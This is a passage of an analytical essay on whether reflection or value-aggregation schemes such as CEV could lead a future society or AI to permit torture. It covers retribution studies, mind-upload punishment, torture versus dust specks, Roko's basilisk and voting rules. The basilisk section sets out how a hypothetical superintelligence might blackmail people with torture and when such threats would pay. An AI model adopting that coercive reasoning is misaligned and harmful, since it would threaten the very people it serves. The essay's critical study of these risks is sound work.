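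A rough calculation suggests that the large effect in the second study was always unlikely. Suppose that the link between free will and retribution in the first study is entirely causal, so that weakening someone's belief by one standard deviation makes him 0.24 standard deviations less retributive. A text that weakens belief by 0.29 should then reduce retribution by

0.29 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

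That is less than a tenth of the effect that the researchers reported with 46 students. An experiment would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. So the failure to find an effect shows that any effect of a short text on people's wish for retribution is probably small, but it doesn't rule one out.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *Not the free will worth looking for*, suggested a different explanation based on four of their own studies. People don't consult their general belief in free will when they judge a particular wrongdoer, so changing that belief has little or no effect on how much they blame him. If that is right, even someone who became completely convinced by Strawson might still want murderers to suffer.

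The correlation itself seems to be real, but small. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people how much punishment someone deserves for small wrongs, such as keeping too much change or driving off after denting a parked car. Within a country, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger were more punitive by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The country averages showed no significant link between belief in free will and support for the death penalty, though with so few countries the researchers could easily have missed one.

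The findings on religion are inconsistent. In the 44 countries, people who considered religion important were more punitive, and religion mattered more than belief in free will. Among the Americans in the 2014 paper, more religious people were slightly less retributive once the researchers controlled for politics and other traits. So it is unclear whether a society that lost its religion would become gentler towards criminals.

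These experiments tested the effects of a few minutes of reading or a few weeks of lectures. Someone who understood in full detail how a killer's childhood and brain had led to the killing might react very differently, and that is closer to what extrapolation would involve. However, a good deal of retribution remained even in the most favourable result. The students who had just read that free will is an illusion still gave about five years of pointless imprisonment to a man who was no longer dangerous.

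### Sentences longer than a human life

Courts can already impose punishments that nobody could live to complete. In 1994 an Oklahoma court sentenced Charles Scott Robinson, who had raped a small child, to 30,000 years in prison. The last 29,900 of those years can't protect anyone, and they seem to express what the court thought he deserved. *Punishment after Life*, a 2024 study of public attitudes to longer-than-life sentences, uses them to find out what rules people follow when they want retribution.

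Technology might one day let courts carry out such sentences. In *Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed the killers of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old English boy whose mother and stepfather had starved him, beaten him and held him under water. They received life sentences with a minimum of thirty years. Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" for what they had done, and listed ways technology could make punishment more severe. Drugs that stopped ageing could make a life sentence last several hundred years. Prisons could use what psychologists know about the perception of time to make a sentence feel longer. They would also have less reason to keep prisoners content if robots replaced the human staff who work among them.

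Her most striking suggestion was to copy a prisoner's mind into a computer and run it faster than a brain. At a speed-up of one million, eight and a half hours on the clock would give the prisoner 8.5 million hours of experience. A year has about 8,766 hours, so

8,500,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 970 years.

That is close to the thousand years Roache mentioned, which she based on Bostrom's figure. A thousand years would take about eight hours and forty-six minutes, and Robinson could serve all 30,000 in eleven days. Roache added that the prisoner could go through several centuries of rehabilitation in the next few hours and come out reformed the same evening. She doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether the upload would be the criminal or only a copy of him. If it is a copy, the court would be punishing someone who had committed no crime.

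Readers of the post found other problems. One pointed out that most prisoners would rather live than die, so extra centuries in an ordinary prison might benefit them. To make those centuries a punishment, the state would have to make life in prison not worth living, which would be torture, and cheaper methods of torture already exist. Another pointed out that Britain could already use whips and racks but doesn't, because it has rejected the idea that a criminal must suffer as much as his victim did. A third noted that sentences could become longer in practice without anyone choosing it, because prisoners now serving nominal terms of hundreds of years would live to serve them if everyone became entitled to life extension.

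Many people thought that Roache was recommending all this, especially after newspapers picked up an interview that she and two colleagues gave to the magazine *Aeon* in 2014. The part republished by Gizmodo included a question about whether it would be unethical to make a child's murderer experience a thousand-year sentence in his mind. *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a critical reply on the same Oxford blog, interpreted her as approving of such technology. In *The future of punishment*, published that March, Roache replied that she did not endorse any of these punishments. She wanted philosophers to assess them before a government adopted them without thinking. She was undecided about retribution in general. It can seem primitive, but it arguably respects criminals as rational agents, because it doesn't use them as a means to a further end.

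Ari Schulman complained in The New Atlantis that the first post made a heated case for harsher punishment without raising a single ethical objection. In his view, Oxford ethicists had a habit of imagining something terrible, giving all the arguments for it, and then claiming they were only asking questions. Dwelling on one possibility in this way can make people forget that they could choose another. Roache replied that she had argued in print since 2008 for assessing technologies in advance, and that people can debate an idea and still decide it's terrible. Schulman said he had no objection to such debates if people were honest about their own positions.

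He was largely right about the first post, though Roache ended it by conceding that people could dispute whether its methods were humane. She later admitted to a reader that the post was more emotional than her usual writing, and that she should have explained the difference between floating an idea and endorsing it. Given that difference, the episode does not show an educated person coming to approve of thousand-year sentences, and the angry reaction suggests that such sentences had few supporters in 2014.

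It does show how someone could come to approve of them without adopting any new moral principle. In her reply to that reader, Roache wrote that if punishment has to be proportionate, rules against inhumane treatment make it hard to give people who torture children what they deserve. Retributivists who believe punishment should be both proportionate and humane therefore have a reason to look for more severe punishments that still count as humane. Roache did not want to look for them herself, but she suspected that somebody eventually would.

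For now, retributivists rarely have to choose between making punishment proportional to the crime and forbidding inhumane treatment, because death limits how much a court can punish anyone. A man who tortured a thousand people has only one lifetime in which to suffer for it. If courts could run minds at any speed for any length of time, they could make his punishment match the total suffering of his victims, and only the rule against inhumane treatment would stand in the way. They would also have less chance to correct a mistake, because a wrongly convicted person could experience a thousand years of punishment before his lawyer finished writing the appeal.

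## Torture as a means to a better outcome

Someone who thinks nobody deserves to suffer can still approve of torture if he believes it would prevent something worse, for example if a prisoner knows where a bomb is. LessWrong users have argued about two stranger cases: torturing one person to spare a huge number of others a trivial discomfort, and a benevolent superintelligence torturing people who had failed to help create it. Both arguments for torture start from a wish to help people, so they could persuade someone who has no cruelty that reflection could correct.

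### One torture or very many dust specks

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, an October 2007 post, Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between two harms. Either one person is tortured for fifty years, or 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye that they barely notice before blinking it away. The specks have no further effects, such as car crashes.

The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. A tower of only three levels equals 7,625,597,484,987, and a tower of four levels equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

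The argument for choosing the torture relies on aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people. Let T be the badness of the torture, s the badness of one speck, and N the number of people who get specks. The specks are worse in total when

N × s > T, or equivalently N > T/s.

If a speck is bad at all and the torture is only finitely bad, some number of specks must be worse.

A LessWrong reader tried to estimate both quantities in a comment, *How bad is the torture option?*. He assumed that people have about ten perceptions a second, and that a moment of torture is 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a dust speck. He put fifty years at about 1.5 billion moments, but that is roughly the number of seconds. At ten moments a second there are about 15.8 billion, so

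T/s ≈ 15,800,000,000 × 524,288 ≈ 8.3 × 10^15.

That is about a million times the number of people now alive. His figures are guesses, but Yudkowsky chose 3^^^3 so that the guesses wouldn't matter. Even if torture were a trillion trillion times worse than this, the specks would still be worse in total.

No physical universe could hold 3^^^3 people, but a civilisation that ran minds on computers around many stars might have 8.3 × 10^15 members. A post-singularity society could therefore face this kind of choice in practice.

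Adding up harms can justify endless torture too, though not in Yudkowsky's original case, because a finite number of momentary specks can't outweigh torture that never stops. However, one of his readers compared the dilemma to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Suppose the child's constant torture spares everyone else a constant irritation as bad as a dust speck. By the reader's figures, the arrangement is worthwhile at every moment, however long it lasts, if the city has more than 524,288 other people.

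Some people already accept that torturing one person is better than letting enough others get dust specks in their eyes. Yudkowsky did not give his own answer in the post, but the economist Robin Hanson soon wrote that torture was the obvious choice. When someone asked Yudkowsky the following January whether he had got his sums wrong, he said no, and added, "I used a number large enough to make math unnecessary." More recently, *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defended the same answer. A future society could come to agree with them without adopting new values, if more people came to hold what is now a minority view.

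Agreeing with them is not quite the same as endorsing torture, because Yudkowsky asked which harm people would prefer to happen. Someone can answer that the specks would be worse and still think that nobody may torture an innocent person to prevent them. To endorse the torture, that person would also have to believe, as most consequentialists do, that people may do whatever leads to the least bad outcome.

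### From torture to dust specks in small steps

Many readers refused to add specks together in the first place. In January 2008 Yudkowsky gave them an argument that doesn't begin with addition.

It would surely be worse for a googol people (10^100) to be tortured for one second less than fifty years than for one person to be tortured for the full fifty. Multiplying the number of victims by a googol again and taking off another second makes the outcome worse still. Fifty years contain about 1.58 billion seconds, so after that many steps the torture lasts almost no time and the number of victims has about 158 billion digits. The pain can then become milder in the same gradual way until it is no worse than a dust speck. Since every step made the outcome worse, the specks at the end must be worse than the torture at the beginning. The number of people needed is enormous, but far smaller than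 3^^^3.

Anyone who still prefers the specks has to give up one of three claims, which cannot all be true:

- A slightly milder harm is worse overall if it happens to enormously more people.
- If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. Philosophers call this transitivity.
- Fifty years of torture for one person is worse than any number of dust specks.

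Most people find all three claims convincing at first. The puzzle could plausibly lead a kind person to approve of torture, since she wants her views to be consistent and might decide that the third claim is the weakest.

She could instead give up the first claim and say that at some point in the series the harm changes in kind. One commenter suggested that a person can recover from a day of torture and go on to do well, but cannot recover from forty years. Then no number of harms that people recover from would add up to one that destroys a life. He admitted that nobody could say on which day recovery becomes impossible. That isn't a serious problem by itself, since some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. But the difference between almost bald and bald is small. This view requires a very large difference between two tortures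 that the victims could hardly tell apart, because one would be worse than any number of the other.

Yudkowsky raised a further objection in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). If some harms are so serious that no number of lesser ones can outweigh them, the lesser harms should almost never affect what we do, because nearly every choice slightly changes the risk of a serious one. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must put preventing harm to humans ahead of their other laws. If they gave it strict priority, they would never act on the others, because there would always be some tiny risk to a human to deal with first. Real people accept small risks of death for minor gains, as when they drive an extra mile to save ten dollars.

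Several of the original commenters applied this reasoning to the dust specks. Each of the 3^^^3 people faces a choice between a certain speck and a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of torture. Blinking one extra time probably raises a person's risk of being kidnapped and tortured by more than that, and everyone would rather blink than have dust in their eye. So each person, thinking only of himself, should prefer the chance of torture to the speck.

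I think this is the most persuasive argument for the torture, but a driver risks his own life for his own convenience. When a government picks one person to torture, that person suffers all the harm and everyone else gets the convenience. The argument would be stronger if everyone had agreed in advance to choosing the victim by lottery, though many people would doubt that such an agreement could still bind someone after ten years of torture.

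### Whether harms to different people add up

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 2026 post *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* objected that suffering exists only in individual minds. On this view, a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are separate events that "never 'meet' to form a collective mountain of pain," while the torture victim feels all of his own agony.

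Nobody feels the total suffering, but that is also true when two people are tortured, and almost everyone thinks two tortures are worse than one. The philosopher John Taurek accepted what the objection implies. In 1977 he argued that if you could save either one stranger or five, you might as well toss a coin, a conclusion few people who choose the dust specks would accept.

The objection also weakens if the choice is repeated, as another commenter suggested. Suppose 8.3 × 10^15 people face the dilemma once for each of them, with a different potential victim each time, and always choose the specks. Each person then gets 8.3 × 10^15 specks, which at ten a second is about 26 million years of continuous dust in the eye. This is no longer obviously better than fifty years of torture each. Someone who prefers the specks could switch once the specks began to ruin people's lives, but would then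 be choosing torture for the remaining victims.

Another approach limits aggregation without abandoning it. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician called Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint close to his. On such views, we should compare each individual's complaint, and a dust speck is too trivial to count against torture. Some philosophers who defend such limits allow many people's broken arms to outweigh one person's broken back, because the harms are close enough in seriousness.

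Scanlon's approach fits most people's judgments very well. It also gives a reason to refuse to torture even if the specks would be worse in total, because it concerns what we owe to each person. However, the small steps are a problem for this approach too, since each harm in the series is close in seriousness to the next. Speed limits are another problem. A higher limit saves millions of drivers a few minutes each and will almost certainly kill somebody. Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that people who accept this have already agreed that enough small benefits can outweigh a life.

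One LessWrong commenter preferred to cap the total badness of dust specks. As more people get specks, each new speck adds less, so even infinitely many never add up to one torture. This view is mathematically consistent, but it makes the badness of a speck in your eye depend on how many strangers on other planets have one. Yudkowsky found this implausible, because saving a life here shouldn't matter less when more lives exist far away.

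Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels gave up transitivity instead. Temkin argued that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Which outcome is worse depends on the number of victims when the two harms are similar, but on the difference in severity when one harm is torture and the other is a speck. So every step in the series can make things worse even though the last outcome is better than the first.

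The standard objection is that such preferences are circular. A ruler who held them would pay to exchange the specks for a slightly worse harm to fewer people, and keep paying for such exchanges until one person was being tortured for fifty years. He would then pay to exchange the torture for the specks, and end up where he started with less money. He might foresee this and refuse the first exchange, but he would still be turning down what he considered an improvement.

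Yudkowsky blamed the popularity of the specks on scope insensitivity, people's tendency to respond much the same way to small and large numbers. In one study he cited, Israeli psychologists asked people to help pay for life-saving treatment. The amount needed was the same whether it would save one sick child or eight, but people gave far more for the one. This is good evidence that our feelings don't track large numbers, but it doesn't show that someone who chooses the specks is miscounting. One commenter, for example, said he would choose the specks even if infinitely many people each got one.

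A critic, Paul Gowder, replied that the case for adding harms also rests on intuitions. Yudkowsky agreed, and said there is nothing else to argue from. So anyone who works through the puzzle has to decide which intuitions to trust. A mind that could grasp huge numbers would lose one bad reason for choosing the specks, but it might keep the better ones, so more thought wouldn't necessarily lead it to choose torture.

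### Roko's argument about a benevolent AI

On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, posting on LessWrong as Roko, argued that a superintelligence carrying out CEV might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all they could to reduce them. People later called this idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of it was supposed to put you in danger.

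Roko relied on timeless decision theory, an unusual theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had proposed. Suppose you play a game against an exact copy of yourself. If you both cooperate, you get $10 each. If you both defect, you get $1 each. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. According to causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, you should defect, because you do better by defecting whatever your copy does. But your copy will choose as you do, so you will get $1 instead of $10. According to timeless decision theory, you should cooperate because your choices will match, even though neither causes the other.

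Roko noticed that the same connection might exist between people living at different times. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob, a machine nobody has built yet, will work. Bob will reward her if she has left him a large sum of money and hurt her if she hasn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, knowing this gives her a reason to pay now. So a future machine could influence someone who died before it was switched on.

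His argument about CEV runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence carrying out CEV will probably exist one day. (A prediction.)
2. It will want to have existed sooner, because it could have saved the people who died while they were waiting for it. (Values.)
3. It will accept torturing some people if this saves many more. (Values.)
4. Some people alive now can predict its behaviour well enough for their choices to depend on what it will really do. (Decision theory.)
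5. It will take that dependence into account, even though their choices are in its past. (Decision theory.)
6. Enough of them will give in to the threat. (Decision theory.)
7. So it will punish those who knew and did not help.

The argument relies on fairly ordinary values. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent those deaths would have a strong reason to want to exist even one day earlier. Someone who accepts torture to prevent dust specks could hardly object to premise 3 by saying that torture is always too bad to justify. Roko thought the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

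Roko thought the threat was a reason never to build an AI of this kind, as Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), although people have often assumed he was trying to frighten them into donating. When another user said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would rule out such threats. His argument therefore resembles Tomasik's later objection that CEV might carry out terrible wishes, except that in Roko's version the terrible plan comes from benevolence.

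### Why the threat would probably fail

The simplest reply is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing those who did not help. Torturing them uses up resources and cannot make the AI arrive any sooner. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, but he also pointed out that it assumes causal decision theory, on which only the effects of a choice matter. Anyone who thinks it rational to cooperate with a copy of themselves has rejected that assumption and needs a further reply.

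That reply concerns premise 4. Suppose that a threat has a probability q of making someone help who otherwise wouldn't, that his help is worth B, and that torturing him if he refuses costs C, including the badness of his suffering. For each person threatened, a policy of carrying out the threat is worth

qB − (1 − q)C.

If B is 99 and C is 1, q only has to be above 1% for the policy to be worthwhile. But carrying out the threat only helps if people can tell whether the AI would really do it. If they can't, they are just as likely to give in to a bluff, and a bluffing AI gets qB without torturing anybody.

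Alice could tell, because she knew exactly how Bob worked. Nobody knows a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet that well. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to arrange it. This is a strong objection to the threat as it applies to people today, but a weaker one for a post-singularity society, whose members might be programs that can read one another's code.

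Such programs could still refuse to give in. If q is zero, threatening them gains nothing, so a firm policy of ignoring blackmail removes the reason to attempt it. In a later discussion of a different problem, Yudkowsky gave an example of how to make a demand unprofitable without always refusing it. Two people have $10 to divide, and you think $5 each is fair. The other person demands $6 and says that otherwise you will both get nothing. You agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average, he then gets slightly less than

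6 × 5/6 = $5,

so he would have done better to ask for the fair share.

Nobody has turned this into a complete theory. One difficulty is that an agent that can act against its own interests to keep a promise can do the same to carry out a threat, so a decision theory that helps agents cooperate may also help them blackmail each other. But if agents find a reliable way to ignore threats, premise 6 fails.

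Other replies are objections to premise 3. Yudkowsky denied that an AI which behaved like this could count as friendly, because torture and blackmail go against common human values. CEV also acts on wishes that people share, and the people it consults would include the intended victims, who have reason to object. Even a strict utilitarian could oppose the policy, since threats of torture are likely to be more common in a world where they work. Yudkowsky later suggested teaching children to destroy anything that threatens others by setting out to do whatever they least want, but never to copy its methods.

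This reply is less secure than the one about verification. Extrapolated humans might be strict utilitarians who had calculated that the threats would save lives. We can rule that out only if we already know something about what people would approve of after reflection. The objections from decision theory don't depend on what people would approve of, and they apply whether the AI is cruel or kind.

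### What Yudkowsky said he believed

Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky responded by calling Roko an idiot and deleting his post. He wrote that blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about them in enough detail, although he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. He then banned the subject from LessWrong for several years, and many outsiders concluded that he and his readers believed Roko.

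In 2014 Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He had thought it obvious that no AI based on CEV would torture people for having heard the argument. But he had worried that some other version, perhaps involving a different kind of AI, might work, and he could see no benefit in exposing people to it. He was also shocked that Roko had published something Roko himself thought might get readers tortured. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish.

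Yudkowsky's writing from 2010 is evidence for this account, which readers might otherwise doubt because people sometimes describe their past beliefs in a flattering way. That year he wrote about distant blackmailers in general and suggested that a friendly AI could cancel out the effects of their threats. In December he wrote that Roko's post was wrong and that correctly programmed friendly AIs should not be a threat. His first reaction does show that he took the wider danger seriously. Bensinger says other users promptly rejected Roko's main points, and Gwern thought only a few took the basilisk very seriously. The episode therefore offers little support for the idea that thoughtful people were coming to approve of such punishment.

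### The dispute of December 2010

Yudkowsky's remark that friendly AIs should not be a threat came in a LessWrong thread called *Best career models for doing research?*, where a discussion of careers had turned into an argument about the deleted post. A commenter found the remark hard to reconcile with another of Yudkowsky's statements, "I do think that TORTURE is the obvious option". The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would torture a hundred people to stop a machine from turning the universe's resources into paperclips, and said he believed Yudkowsky would.

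The commenter then argued that any friendly AI is a threat to somebody. An AI that carried out the wishes of humans could be a disaster for aliens, or for anyone who opposed CEV. He asked how he could be sure that CEV's supporters, if they accepted all that, wouldn't favour torturing some people to ensure that CEV came about. The people he imagined being tortured were themselves supporters of CEV, as Roko's potential donors were.

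One reply complained that you can counter almost any general statement by inventing a case it wasn't meant to cover. That is a fair defence of the remark about correctly programmed AIs, but it doesn't answer the question about their supporters, because someone who believes the whole future is at stake may think he really is in the extreme case.

Another participant challenged Yudkowsky's confidence that Roko was wrong, arguing that Yudkowsky either knew more about decision theory than he had revealed or was rejecting any theory that led to an unpleasant conclusion. The participant had tried and failed to define blackmail in a way that separated it from ordinary bargaining. Someone else suspected that people wanted a definition that made resisting blackmail always rational, and feared that resisting it was not always rational.

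The thread also discussed Roko's claim that a senior member of the institute had criticised him for being unwilling, in theory, to suffer torture or rape for the cause. The member replied that they had been roommates discussing thought experiments. He said he had criticised Roko for exaggerating his own altruism, and had teased him for giving torture and humiliation more weight, compared with death, than the member himself did. He had never heard anyone there promise severe sacrifices. He hoped he would accept a week of torture himself if refusing meant a 50% chance that the Earth would be destroyed, but he would not make a large sacrifice for a tiny change in the odds. This gives some reassurance about the people involved, but it concerns what they would accept for themselves, and the commenter had asked what they might do to others.

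Consequentialism alone could not give him the certainty he wanted. A consequentialist who would torture a hundred people to save everyone can promise not to torture supporters of CEV only if he expects that torturing them would do more harm than good. Usually it would, since a project that tortured its supporters would soon lose them, but the promise is only as reliable as that prediction.

Yudkowsky had already offered a better safeguard. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* he observed that people prefer unconditional rules because conditional ones are easy to abuse, and that a government would "drive a truck through" any loophole that allowed torture. Another 2008 essay argued that humans should keep to some moral rules even when breaking them seems certain to do good, because our brains evolved to find noble excuses for seizing power. Someone who follows this advice would refuse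 to torture for CEV, however good the argument for it looked. But Yudkowsky thought this reason might not apply to a well-designed AI, whose mind would not have evolved to deceive itself. He said he would not be alarmed if such an AI judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five.

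## How combining many people's values could permit torture

In the cases so far, somebody had to come to approve of torture, whether out of cruelty, a belief that the victims deserved it or a wish to do good. But a society could also permit torture that hardly any of its members want, because of the rule it uses to combine their wishes. CEV needs a rule for combining wishes because it is based on everyone's, and people disagree.

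### A majority that doesn't mind

In 2004, Yudkowsky himself asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice once their wishes were extrapolated. That 20% might be enough to account for all the famous acts of kindness. The other 80%, whom he called bastards, wouldn't vote to send themselves to everlasting hell, because they are selfish. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would pass because it would disadvantage none of the six billion people voting except the 20% who care about fairness. He wrote that, as he then understood CEV, this was "a real possibility".

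Most of the 80% need not want to torture anyone. They might vote for the rule because they want to do as they like with their own machines and don't much care what other people do with theirs. Suppose one person in a million then used this freedom to torture, and each torturer ran a million victims. Six billion people would include 6,000 torturers, who would have six billion victims between them, one for every voter. This could happen even though the voters endorsed torture only in the weak sense of judging it permissible.

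Yudkowsky imagined worse votes too. The 80% might rewrite the procedure to count only themselves, or make sure that the 20% also grew up selfish.

He still refused to rule these outcomes out in advance, because an extra clause would add complexity and might forbid something that made more sense than he realised. He also saw no point in asking humanity if the programmers were going to adjust the result until they liked it. They could refuse to switch the AI on, or let a Last Judge look at the outcome first, but they could not edit the outcome. If the first attempt looked bad, he would allow them about three tries with different starting points, such as an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

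Christian Rovner, who had sent Yudkowsky questions about the proposal, was uncomfortable that a majority could vote away an inalienable right. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of such a right only from the people who believe in it, because it isn't recorded anywhere else. If most extrapolated people don't believe in it, they might win. He guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights, but said that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

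Rovner's own sympathies were libertarian. Giving each person his own wish, instead of combining everyone's, might avoid a cruel majority, but Yudkowsky objected that a collective procedure can later become an individual one, and not the other way round. An individual procedure could also permit torture more directly, because if each person alone rules his own corner of the universe, a sadist can fill his with minds created to suffer. The 80% in Yudkowsky's example would be voting for something quite close to this.

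### Numbers, strength and the power to block

Under the rules Yudkowsky first proposed for CEV, agreement grows as more people actively share a wish, and as they hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It shrinks as more people actively oppose the wish, though muddled opposition counts for less. He also wanted agreement to be easier to counter than to create.

These rules would usually help the victim of a proposed torture, who opposes it as strongly as possible, but how much they help depends on the details. Suppose that *n* people each want one victim tortured, with strength *h*, that the victim resists with strength *v*, and that nobody else cares. The table compares three ways of counting when *h* is 1 and *v* is a million. In the second, nobody's wish can count for more than a cap, *c*, of 10. The last column makes blocking easier by multiplying all opposition by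 100.

| Way of counting | Torture wins if | Supporters needed | Supporters needed if opposition counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all the strengths | *nh* > *v* | more than 1,000,000 | more than 100,000,000 |
| Cap each person's strength at *c* | *nh* > *c* | more than 10 | more than 1,000 |
| Give the victim no vote | *nh* > 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the strengths of people's preferences protects the victim from a few sadists but not from a very large audience. If a hundred million and one people would each mildly enjoy watching, their preferences outweigh the victim's even with the extra weight on opposition. This is the same argument as the one for torture over dust specks, except that each of the many people would lose a small pleasure rather than get a dust speck in the eye.

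A cap on the strength of each person's wish can stop a single fanatic from outweighing the victim. If the fanatic's wish had a strength of five million, a cap of 10 would make his wish and the victim's count for 10 each, and he would not get his way. But the victim usually has the strongest wish of all, so a cap usually reduces their influence the most, even though they most need protection. One person, one vote is the extreme case, in which any two people can outvote a third.

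Giving opposition extra weight doesn't protect a victim who has no vote, because the victim's opposition isn't counted at all. One person's idle curiosity is then enough to permit the torture, unless somebody else objects on the victim's behalf. The minds in Yudkowsky's example have no vote because they don't exist when the vote takes place.

They would have to rely on the kind 20%. If each of the 80% wants a free hand with strength *h*, and each of the 20% objects to the torture with strength *b*, the objectors win when

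0.2*b* > 0.8*h*, or *b* > 4*h*.

Many people who hate cruelty would probably hate the torture of millions much more than four times as strongly as a typical computer owner wants to be left alone. So although Yudkowsky said the permissive rule would pass, it might not pass under his own rules about strength. However, he demoted those rules to optional additions, partly so that a large enough majority could rewrite the procedure without having to compromise. Such a majority could also remove the minority's power to block.

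Blocking also works only if the AI would have to act for the torture to happen. Here, private owners do the torturing and the AI doesn't intervene, so the 20% would need it to enforce a ban. Under Yudkowsky's early rules they might get one, because ruling out a narrow range of futures takes less agreement than bringing one about. But the AI would have to look inside everyone's computers to enforce the ban, and the majority could claim the right to block that intrusion. In Arbital's later wording, the AI acts to the extent that most existing people would want the same things. If most of them don't care about the created minds, the AI has no instruction to protect those minds.

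Nobody knows how to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's, so the figure of a million was an assumption. Discounting muddled wishes could also favour people who want torture. Many people hate torture but feel that some criminals deserve it, so their opposition would be discounted, while a fanatic may have no such conflict and so keep full weight.

### The argument over Tomasik's critique

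When a friend of Tomasik's posted his critique of CEV on LessWrong in January 2013, readers disagreed about whether people who want others tortured were much of a threat. Tomasik had mentioned people who believe that sinful children should burn forever in red-hot ovens. He argued that some people's wish to have others tortured might survive any amount of learning, because people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree about it.

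Mestroyer, a reader of Tomasik, was not worried. He wrote that people who value the eternal torture of others don't value it nearly as much as the victims would hate it. This argument corresponds to the first row of the table, and it is a good answer when few people value such torture.

Another reader, DanArmak, asked what would happen if most people agreed on torturing a few. Mestroyer admitted he would not accept the result. He supported CEV only because he thought that situation unlikely, and would have preferred an AI that followed his own extrapolated values.

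In the same comment, DanArmak had also pointed out that a group could create its own majority by copying its members. If one uploaded mind and all its copies copied themselves every hour, there would be 2^33 of them after 33 hours, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people now alive. Mestroyer replied that CEV could change its own rules to give copies less weight or forbid copying. DanArmak asked whose values would justify the change, and Mestroyer answered that it would be the values of the population before the copying started.

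This answer works if everyone knows when the race started, but Tomasik had already suggested in the essay that no starting date is neutral. There are many Catholics partly because their church discouraged birth control, and he saw no reason to undo one kind of growth and not another. Giving copies less weight could also endanger them. Suppose all 8.6 billion copies share a single vote, and somebody wants to torture one of them. The copy's wish not to be tortured has a strength of a million, but it now counts for only about 0.0001, so one person with a wish of strength 1 outvotes it. A rule that stops copies from taking over would therefore give them very little protection from torture, unless it treated a copy's resistance to its own torture differently from its other wishes.

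The reader jimrandomh thought that sinful children's desire not to be tortured would outweigh the wish to torture them, and that this wish would disappear anyway "with a slight increase in intelligence and wisdom". He preferred to count such wishes and let other wishes cancel them, because if programmers could exclude values they disliked, every group would race to finish its own AI first.

Pablo, the friend who had posted the essay, complained that defenders of CEV could answer any objection by saying that people would behave better if they were smarter. He thought they needed to give a reason for believing this, and he saw "a lot of handwaving". One reader offered a reason, arguing that human brains are so alike that people could disagree fundamentally after ideal reflection only if some of them had massively complex mutations. But people who want the same thing can still be in conflict.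 Another reader observed that two people who both want to be richer than everyone around them can't both succeed. Similarly, two enemies with identical psychology could each want the other to suffer.

A reader in the same thread made a more practical suggestion about farm animals. Most people who buy hamburgers want the taste and have no wish for the animal to suffer, so an AI could give them hamburgers without the suffering. If a sadist wants only the appearance of a victim, the AI could likewise give him a convincing puppet that feels nothing. This would satisfy many cruel wishes without hurting anyone, but not those of a person who wants his victim to feel pain or believes that justice requires it.

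Tomasik later wrote in an update to the post that in 2013 and 2014 he became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, and to compromise between value systems in general. He still thought pure CEV was unlikely to happen and worried about its possible conclusions. But he now thought that people cooperate to avoid ending up with nothing, and can't expect to get everything they want. In the original essay, he had considered preferring an AI that turned the world into paperclips, since that future might contain less suffering. One reader pointed out that this depends on how heavily one weighs suffering against happiness, and that Tomasik gives suffering far more weight than most people do.

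### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

Adding up people's wishes can leave a minority with nothing, so some writers have proposed bargaining instead. In 2009 Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Arbital adapted the idea to CEV in 2016. Each person gets a delegate, who negotiates with the others and then votes on what kind of AI to build next. The delegates must act as if one vote will be picked at random and carried out, although it won't be. This gives even a small group something to bargain with, because every vote seems to have some chance of deciding the outcome.

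Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that this version of CEV gives great power to people who want to hurt others. He imagined a small group of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and want an AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They are not bluffing, and they think an AI that let heretics go unpunished would be unethical. But they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

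Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the side in question.

| Outcome | Value to the 99% | Value to the fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| The future the 99% want | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000 | 100 |
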